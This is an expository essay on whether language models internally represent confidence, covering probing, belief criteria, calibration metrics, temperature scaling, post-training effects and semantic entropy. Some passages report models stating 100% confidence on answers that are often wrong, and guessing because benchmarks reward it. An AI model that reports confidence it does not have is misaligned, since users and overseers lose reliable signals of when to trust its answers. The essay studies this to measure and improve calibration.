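The probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(P) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech. This alone is a weak result. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system.

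To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher erases it from the activations and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses information about singular and plural, removing that information should move the split towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the edit has changed the tense but not the number. A convincing edit must leave other properties alone, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties.

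To test for misrepresentation, the researcher instead edits BERT's activations so that probes correctly identify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, its original mistake probably came from a false representation, because there would have been nothing to correct if the activations had carried no information about parts of speech.

Yetman objects that Harding's scheme ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. He also thinks that misrepresentation needs no criterion of its own, because neither representing something nor misrepresenting it explains success or failure by itself. Even if he is right, the correction experiment is worth doing because it can distinguish a false representation from a missing one. For confidence, it would distinguish a network that wrongly represents its answer as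 reliable from one that doesn't represent reliability at all.

None of these tests fully settles which property a state represents. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. A pattern that represented bridges or famous landmarks in general would respond to it too, so the researchers who found the pattern checked that it reached its highest values only for this bridge. When they amplified it, the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. A supposed confidence signal likewise needs to be checked to see whether it is specific to confidence.

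### What a belief requires

Confidence in a claim is a degree of belief, and an internal state must do more than mark a grammatical property to count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a way the network marks sentences as true, false or likely to some degree, and then uses that mark to compute its output.

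Accuracy means that the marks should mostly be right where the network ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. But questions with agreed answers are a biased sample, because on them truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that recognised true statements with high accuracy. Their data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein showed that the probes had found something that accompanied truth only in sentences of that kind. When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

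Coherence means that a network's credences should fit together. A network that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording a claim should not change the credence. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is too weak by itself, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.

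Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs from a network's activations should work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this on practical grounds, since only a uniform method lets researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth themselves. The early evidence was somewhat unfavourable, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating activations for true statements from those for false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

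Use is the hardest criterion to test, because the predicted behaviour depends on the model's goal. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start to recommend the newspaper. This prediction assumes that the model's goal is to give honest advice. A model whose goal is to mislead would benefit just as much from true beliefs but would give different advice.

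Herrmann and Levinstein see accuracy as the counterpart of Harding's information criterion. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because any state that marks sentences as true can also mark false sentences as true. Coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart in her scheme, but they matter a great deal for confidence. If one signal in a network predicts errors in arithmetic and an unrelated signal predicts errors in geography, both signals are useful warnings, but "the network's confidence" doesn't name a single state.

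### Confidence and the output distribution

Li and colleagues do not apply their conditions to confidence, but their requirement that a model be emergent limits what a probe can show about it. A network computes its output from its activations, so anything that can be calculated from the output can also be recovered from the activations. If confidence is a simple function of the output distribution, decoding it from the activations therefore shows nothing further. For example, when a network gives "David" a probability of 0.67, a probe on the last layer can recover that figure because a matrix and the softmax step produce it from the same vector. "67% confident" is still true of the network on the output reading, but the internal-state reading requires a variable that the output does not contain.

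Suppose a network gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 200 questions. It gets 90 of the first hundred right and 50 of the second hundred. Its probabilities are well calibrated, since 140 of the 200 answers are right, but they don't distinguish the two groups. If a probe on the activations gave about 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, the activations would contain information about correctness that the answer's probability lacks.

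That would not be enough, because if the first hundred questions were about films and the second hundred about tax law, the probe might only have detected the topic, which anyone could read from the question. In that case, the estimate would not be learned in Li and colleagues' sense. Later computation would also have to use the estimate, for example when the network hedges.

A variable can affect a language model's output even if it is missing from the output distribution at one token, because the model produces a new distribution at every token. For example, a variable may leave no simple trace in the probabilities for the answer and still affect whether the model adds "but I'm not certain" a few tokens later.

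The definition of "simple" also matters when comparing an internal state with the output. The probability of the chosen answer is one number, but the output contains a logit for every token in the vocabulary. There are usually far more tokens than entries in the final vector, so the full set of logits normally determines that vector. Any weighted sum of the vector's entries is then also a weighted sum of logits, so nothing that a linear probe finds in the last layer can be emergent. An experiment that compares a probe on thousands of activations with a single probability may therefore favour the activations only because there are more of them. A fairer experiment would train the same kind of probe on the logits.

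*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much activations reveal about a property beyond what a baseline reveals. In its case study, the baseline was a word's identity and one of the properties was the word's part of speech. The study found such properties accessible in deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. The same method could test for confidence, with the output distribution as the baseline. Researchers would train one probe on the output alone and another on the output together with the activations, and see how much better the second predicts which answers are right.

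*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that output-based confidence added little information beyond the activations, which is unsurprising because the network computes its output from them. Whether the activations add anything to the output matters more, and the study is less encouraging on that question, because the activations and output-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

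The same test applies to uncertainty. The spread of the output distribution is calculated from the output, so it cannot count as a separate internal state. A model might give heads and tails 0.5 each because a coin is fair, and give two names 0.5 each because it lacks the information to determine which is right. An internal variable that distinguished these cases would pass the test.

### Can one find any algorithm in any network?

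The restriction to simple functions is important. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without it in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires an alignment map, which matches aspects of the activations to steps of the algorithm.

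Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to mirror the algorithm's steps.
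- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, because each layer preserves all the information in the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that researchers would like to attribute to the network.

In experiments, such maps fitted even networks that could not do the task. One test sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a flexible non-linear map, it matched untrained language models perfectly. A model with 410 million parameters began to master the task only at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training.

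This rules out any definition that allows an arbitrary map. Li and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by restricting g, but the restriction depends heavily on assumptions about how networks store information. A linear g will miss anything stored in a non-linear form, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information this way. Harding suggests using probes that plausibly resemble the way later layers read the information, and preferring the smallest that succeeds, but she leaves open exactly which probes qualify.

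The experiments also suggest some safeguards. A map that works on new material deserves more trust, because the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Linear maps followed the network's real performance more closely and came near to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. Researchers can also run control tasks to check how much a probe learns by itself.

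### Actions and understanding

Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition and defer them to future work. A network could satisfy the definition by representing where the robot is, even if it couldn't compute where the robot would be after a left turn. A natural extension would add a function that takes the present description and an action and returns the next description, and would require evidence that the network computes it. Without that extension, a positive result establishes only that the network has a map in Andreas's sense.

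Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, define a world model as an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that even a model of this kind can fall short of human understanding. They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets it up for 641 and asks why a certain domino never falls. Tracking every domino gives the answer that none of its neighbours fell, but the better answer is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about proofs, where one can check that every step is valid without grasping why the steps come in that order.

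An obvious reply is to include "641 is prime" in the world model. Gupta and Pruthi think this would make the idea of a world model harder to refute. That risk is smaller under Li and colleagues' definition, because primality would be another description that researchers could try, and might fail, to read from the network with a simple function.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires less for understanding. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable predictions. Memorised examples don't count, because they compress nothing. Freeborn intends this as a thin notion that allows for degrees. Gupta and Pruthi decline to define understanding and do not deny that AI systems could achieve it. Their disagreement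 with Freeborn is mostly about how much the word "understanding" should require. On either account, a network that tracks every domino and uses the result has an internal model of the dominoes, whether or not it understands prime numbers.

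## What calibration measures

Calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of success, is a property that researchers can check without looking inside the network.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define this for a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of several classes. Let Y be the correct answer, Ŷ the network's answer and P̂ its confidence in that answer. Calibration is perfect if

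Pr(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

Confidence is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are right. This definition uses only the number attached to each answer and whether the answer was right, not where the number came from. It therefore applies equally to token probabilities, the percentages a chatbot states and a weather forecaster's chance of rain.

No finite test can check every value of p, since a network may output 0.731 only once. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_m out of N:

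ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

A bin that holds 200 of 1,000 answers, with average confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.75, adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the total. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to questions it gets right half the time, and 50% to an equal number that it gets right 90% of the time. If one bin holds both groups, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70% and the ECE is 0. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) criticizes researchers for rarely justifying their choice of bins.

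### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose two forecasters judge the same 100 claims, 70 of which are true. Forecaster A says 70% for every claim. Forecaster B says 90% for 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 50% for the other 50, of which 25 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is more useful. Someone with time to check only 50 claims could check the ones B put at 50% and find 25 of the 30 false ones, while A's forecasts wouldn't help them choose which claims to check.

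The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. For A, each true claim contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and each false one 0.7² = 0.49, which gives an average of 0.21. For B, the sum over all 100 claims is 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.25 = 17, or 0.17 per claim.

Now add forecaster C, who divides the claims as B does but says 100% for the first group and 80% for the second.

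| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B: 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| C: 100% and 80% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The last column, AUROC, measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. It is the probability that a random true claim has a higher score than a random false one, with ties counting as half. C has the same AUROC as B because only the order of the scores matters, but C has the worst Brier score of the three.

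The Brier score can be split into parts that explain this. Take a group of claims that all have the forecast p_k, and let o_k be the share of them that are true. The average squared error in the group is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaging over all groups, with ō as the overall share of true claims, gives

Brier = Σ_k (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is miscalibration, which is 0 for A and B and 0.05 for C. The second, called resolution, measures how much the share of true claims varies between groups. It is 0 for A, who has only one group, and 0.04 for B and C. The final term depends only on the claims and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three. B therefore scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

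In real models too, one confidence score can have better discrimination but worse calibration than another. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several confidence scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The average probability of the answer's tokens had the best AUROC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36. A linear probe on the last layer had a much better ECE, 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55, not far above chance. Discrimination is the more informative measure for anyone looking for an internal estimate of being right, because poor calibration is easy to correct afterwards by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't make them distinguish right answers from wrong ones if they don't already.

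### Correcting the scale with one number

The standard correction for miscalibration dates from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. They found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, while an older five-layer network had 4.9%. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

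Their remedy, temperature scaling, does not change the trained network. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples the network has not seen. Adjusting this single number reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The predicted classes stayed the same because changing the temperature preserves the order of the logits. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that no other linear rescaling of the logits preserves the predicted classes in general, and traced the basic idea to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958.

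Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of possible answers to one question, but it can change how different questions rank by confidence. Suppose the answers to one question have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while another question has a top answer at 0.45 and eleven others at 0.05 each. At temperature 1, the first question's top answer has the higher probability. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities of the two top answers become about 0.51 and 0.88, reversing their order.

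The correction lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing the activations, so the improvement doesn't show that the network gained information about its own reliability, nor did the higher error show that it lacked such information.

A model's stated confidence can also be uninformative even when its other behaviour is informative. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 250 questions about logical fallacies. Both models stated 100% confidence in every answer, but only about two thirds of their answers were right. When asked to think again, however, models tended to abandon wrong answers more often than right ones. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models had no coherent internal sense of confidence, partly because the wording of the request affected how often they changed their answers. The constant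 100% would not have been enough to support that conclusion, since a model might have a usable signal and fail to report it.

### Why prediction rewards calibration

A forecaster can get an ECE of 0 by always stating the overall success rate, as A does. The Brier score is harder to do well on because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If a claim has probability p of being true and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

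Language models learn by minimizing another proper scoring rule, log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "the" follows a certain kind of phrase 60% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 70%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673, so training moves the model's probability toward 60%.

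Kalai, Nachum and colleagues generalise this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They take all the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all the model's probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals the total probability that the model gives to these texts minus their actual share of the data. If the two differ, a small change in s would lower the loss, so the loss is not at a minimum. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues proved the stronger result that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence levels would reduce its loss.

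The theorem does not guarantee that training finds every such remapping. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the ones that are easy for the network to learn. This is plausible for a single token, because the network already outputs its probability, but less obvious for the meaning of a whole answer. The argument also applies only to data similar to that on which the loss is low. Guo and colleagues also trained their classifiers with log loss, and the classifiers became overconfident on new images.

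We should therefore expect successful training on text to produce calibrated next-token probabilities. These probabilities fit the first-order account of confidence and are not evidence that the model also evaluates its answer separately.

Calibration does not make a model truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved that a calibrated model must make some false claims about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained on that text alone should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that has no information about a date can be perfectly calibrated by spreading its probability over the whole year. The software then picks one day at random, and the reader sees a definite answer that is probably false.

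### What post-training changes

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, often replaces log loss with rewards. OpenAI's 2023 results, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model, measuring calibration over the meaning of whole answers. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

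Many recent models learn to reason by receiving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess scores the same as a sure answer, so this training doesn't reward models for distinguishing the two. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that such training increased the calibration error of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from 0.312 to 0.362, a modest rise from an already high level.

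Damani and colleagues' results show that the ECE can improve even as a model's stated confidence becomes useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the ECE of the model's verbal confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 after this kind of training, while accuracy rose to 63%. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time also has an ECE of 0.37. The AUROC was 0.50, meaning that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other datasets, accuracy was 54% and the ECE was 0.46, which is also consistent with constant 100% confidence.

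Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. Their model stated a confidence q with each answer. It received 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q in either case. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability accurately. Log loss would not work in place of the squared error, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. With the squared error, the ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.03 and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

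Post-training can either harm or improve calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples produced much better calibration than reinforcement learning, but smaller gains in accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that either method alone made calibration worse on trivia questions, while fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning improved it. The effect of fine-tuning probably depends on whose answers the examples contain, because log loss rewards a model for matching those answers, regardless of how often its own answers are correct.

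Part of the overconfidence may come from the chat format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. A pure estimate of whether the answer is right should not depend on who gave it.

There is little evidence on how well calibrated the most capable models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Benchmarks give developers little reason to report them. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks award nothing for "I don't know", so a guess always has a higher expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold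 t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average, and one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

### Calibrated on which questions?

Calibration is a property of a predictor on a particular population of questions. A single answer given at 70% confidence, whether right or wrong, doesn't show that 70% was the wrong figure. A model that is calibrated on one set of questions may not be calibrated on another. Damani and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 across the six other datasets. Its AUROC hardly changed, at 0.69 and 0.68, so the problem was mainly the scale of its confidence scores. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier study that found image classifiers' calibration deteriorated on unfamiliar data. Lee and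 Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that language models remain overconfident on unfamiliar questions even after training that targets calibration.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated over a whole population and still make large errors on groups within it. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated over the 100 claims, but its confidence is 20 points too low on the first of B's groups and 20 points too high on the second. If the groups were questions from two kinds of patient, patients of the second kind who relied on A's overall record would trust its forecasts too much.

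Requiring calibration in every subgroup is too demanding, because the smallest subgroup is a single question, where only 0% and 100% can match the result. A forecaster would have to know every answer to meet the requirement. Any claim of calibration therefore depends on a choice of groups. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They grouped the problems by type and used the model's success rate on each type as the target. They note that this could teach the model low confidence in 10 × 10 = 100, because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

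### The imitation objection

Different mechanisms can produce the same calibration curve. A model might estimate whether its particular answer is right, recognise the type of question and output the usual success rate for that type, or register how strongly its output distribution favours one answer. If these three signals are correlated across a test's questions, we can't tell from the curve which one the model used.

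In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found two such mechanisms. They trained ten models to predict, before answering, whether they would get factual multiple-choice questions right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' actual accuracy. In other domains, the predictions instead tracked how concentrated the models' answer distributions were. Accuracy and concentration differ most when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, which is when a warning would be most useful.

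Lin and colleagues raised the objection that a model could simply imitate a calibrated person. They replied that a person's confidence would have been wrong for GPT-3, which beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at problems like 2 × 3 × 7. Their results also didn't depend on what confidence words mean to people. Training worked slightly better when the five confidence levels had arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" than when they ran from "lowest" to "highest".

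This answers the objection about imitating people, but the model could still have learned a simple rule from its own success rates, such as giving low confidence when the numbers are large. To test this, Lin and colleagues built a simple predictor from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3's stated confidence did clearly better on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against the predictor's 0.177. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 100, the scores were almost equal, at 0.290 and 0.297, although GPT-3 was better calibrated. The simple predictor therefore doesn't fully explain the results, but a slightly more complex one might.

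### What good calibration rules out

If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on new questions, and those it gives with 50% confidence are right half the time, then something in its computation must respond to a feature of the question or answer that correlates with being right. That feature could be as simple as the topic. Forecaster A's record doesn't support this inference, because a forecaster could produce that record by knowing only the overall success rate. The inference therefore depends on resolution as well as calibration.

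Calibration is also evidence against a particular explanation when the test can separate that explanation from others. If a model is calibrated even though it succeeds and fails on different questions from people, it is less likely to be copying human confidence. If its scores still distinguish right from wrong answers within each topic, it is less likely to be following a rule about topics. A model's success on tests like these with unfamiliar material would be hard to explain unless it had some estimate of its own reliability. That estimate might still be only the output distribution, because calibration doesn't show whether the model also computes a probability separately and uses it.

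## From token probabilities to confidence in a claim

Calibration tests compare confidence figures with results, but researchers testing a language model first have to produce those figures. The network assigns probabilities only to tokens, not to propositions such as the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street describe three methods that researchers use to estimate a model's credence, or degree of confidence, in a proposition.

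The simplest method is to ask the model. A researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and takes the reply, perhaps "75%", as the credence. Another method is to ask who directed the film 100 times, in separate conversations, and count the answers. If the model names Fincher 95 times, its credence that he directed the film is supposedly about 95%, but if it names him 40 times and other directors the other 60, its credence is supposedly about 40%. A researcher with access to the output distribution can instead present the claim, ask "True or False?" and look up the probability the model assigns to "True". Keeling and Street argue that all three methods could give wrong results even if models do have credences.

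### Chance, temperature and sampling

When a model states "75%", the software has drawn those tokens at random from the output distribution, and another draw might have produced "90%", so a single reply can't establish what the credence is. Researchers can ask many times and see where the replies cluster. If most of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, then 95% seems a fair reading, just as a person who is about 95% sure might give slightly different figures on different occasions. But asking then becomes a form of repeated sampling, and its results depend on settings that the user chooses.

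One of these is the temperature. If each name is a single token and the three directors have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises Fincher's probability from 40% to 79%.

The sampling method has a similar effect. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.3, Fincher is the only candidate left, so the model outputs his name every time and seems certain.

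Keeling and Street offer a partial reply to their own objection. Developers normally train models at temperature 1, so training adjusts the probabilities at that temperature. A top-p threshold of 1 excludes no tokens, so the software samples from the whole learned distribution. These settings are therefore not arbitrary, and researchers who use them avoid the distortion. But Keeling and Street still lack a reason to expect that a credence, if there is one, would show up in how often the model gives an answer.

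### Which tokens count as "yes"

Looking up a probability avoids the randomness of sampling, but researchers must choose which tokens to look up. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.10 to "Sure", 0.15 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.03 to all other tokens combined. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such probabilities into a credence.

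| Rule | Credence |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and its synonyms | 0.70 |
| "Yes" and its synonyms, as a share of all yes and no answers | 0.82 |

They reject the simplest rule because it ignores other ways of agreeing. Including the probabilities of synonyms solves that problem, but the credences in a claim and its denial then add up to less than 1, because irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" also get some probability. Dividing by the total probability of the yes and no answers removes the irrelevant tokens, but it also removes "Probably", which is a good answer.

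One could try to convert "Probably" into a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models translate most such words into percentages much as people do. But the models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people, so the conversion adds its own error. It is also unclear how to combine a 70% probability of a flat "yes" with a 12% probability of a hedge. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change the probabilities, although it asks the same thing.

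These objections are convincing against any formula that claims to define a credence exactly. But a measurement can be useful without being exact, just as a thermometer with a slightly inaccurate scale is useful if its reading rises and falls with the temperature. However, people could check early thermometers against freezing and boiling water, and nobody has an independent measurement of a model's credence to check these methods against.

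### Grouping answers by meaning

The problem of synonyms is worse when a model answers in its own words. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability between them, so each may have a low probability even if the model almost always names Paris. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed using entropy to measure the spread over meanings instead of wordings. This entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method into a four-step test for arbitrary errors.

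1. Draw several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model judges this by comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, where the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If these are not available, use the group's share of the samples.
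4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

Suppose that six of ten answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and one is "Rome". Treating each string as a different answer gives an entropy, in units called nats, of

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.90

Grouping by meaning puts nine answers together, and the entropy falls to

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

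If the three "It's Paris" answers had been "Madrid" instead, the entropy over strings would still be 0.90, but the entropy over meanings would rise to 0.90 too. Only the entropy over meanings distinguishes a model that varies its wording from one that varies its answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. Another method, which scored 0.698, was to show the model several of its own answers and look up the probability that it would call the main one true. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 but excluded the least likely tokens, so by Keeling and Street's standard they slightly understated the spread.

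The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception. It can also group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as different in meaning and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued, but their experiment supports only a weaker claim. They calculated the entropy from outside the network, and its success shows that the spread of a model's answers carries information about its errors. The network itself may or may not compute anything similar. A loaded die that lands on six 90% of the time also has low entropy, but it contains no estimate of how likely a six is.

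### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues have since supplied part of the explanation that Keeling and Street found missing. They group a model's sampled answers by meaning and define its confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. They then compare this confidence with how often the most common answer is right. Calibration in this sense is surprising, because pre-training scores individual tokens rather than the meaning of whole answers.

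Their explanation builds on the fact that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence levels would reduce the loss. To correct overconfidence in an answer, a model has to make every wording of it less likely. Because it produces text one token at a time, it must begin the correction at the first token, before any answer exists. At that point, it needs information about how likely it is to end up answering, say, "Paris".

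Nakkiran and colleagues proved that if this information is available at every token, a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction. It is still a conjecture that training produces this addition, but the theory makes testable predictions. Base models, which have had only the initial training on text, should be calibrated when they answer directly, while models that developers have tuned with other objectives need not be. Step-by-step reasoning should harm calibration, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

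To test this, they ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, one at grade-school level and one at competition level. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

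Step-by-step reasoning made the base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but often only modestly more common than the others. A model that produced the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every problem would have a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. Its answers would vary more because of mistakes in individual attempts than because of uncertainty about the result.

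The researchers also tested the central idea more directly. They took base models from the Qwen2.5 family and trained a small add-on for each to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on learned this easily, but calibration was poor where the add-on had difficulty learning it, mostly in the cases with step-by-step reasoning.

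This is some of the best evidence from outputs for the internal-state reading, because the theory requires a model to have information about its answer before writing it. But the add-on shows only that this information is easy to extract with training, not that the original network uses it. The information is also about what the model will say rather than whether it is true. On questions about common misconceptions, a model could predict its own answer perfectly and still be wrong, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to be calibrated there.

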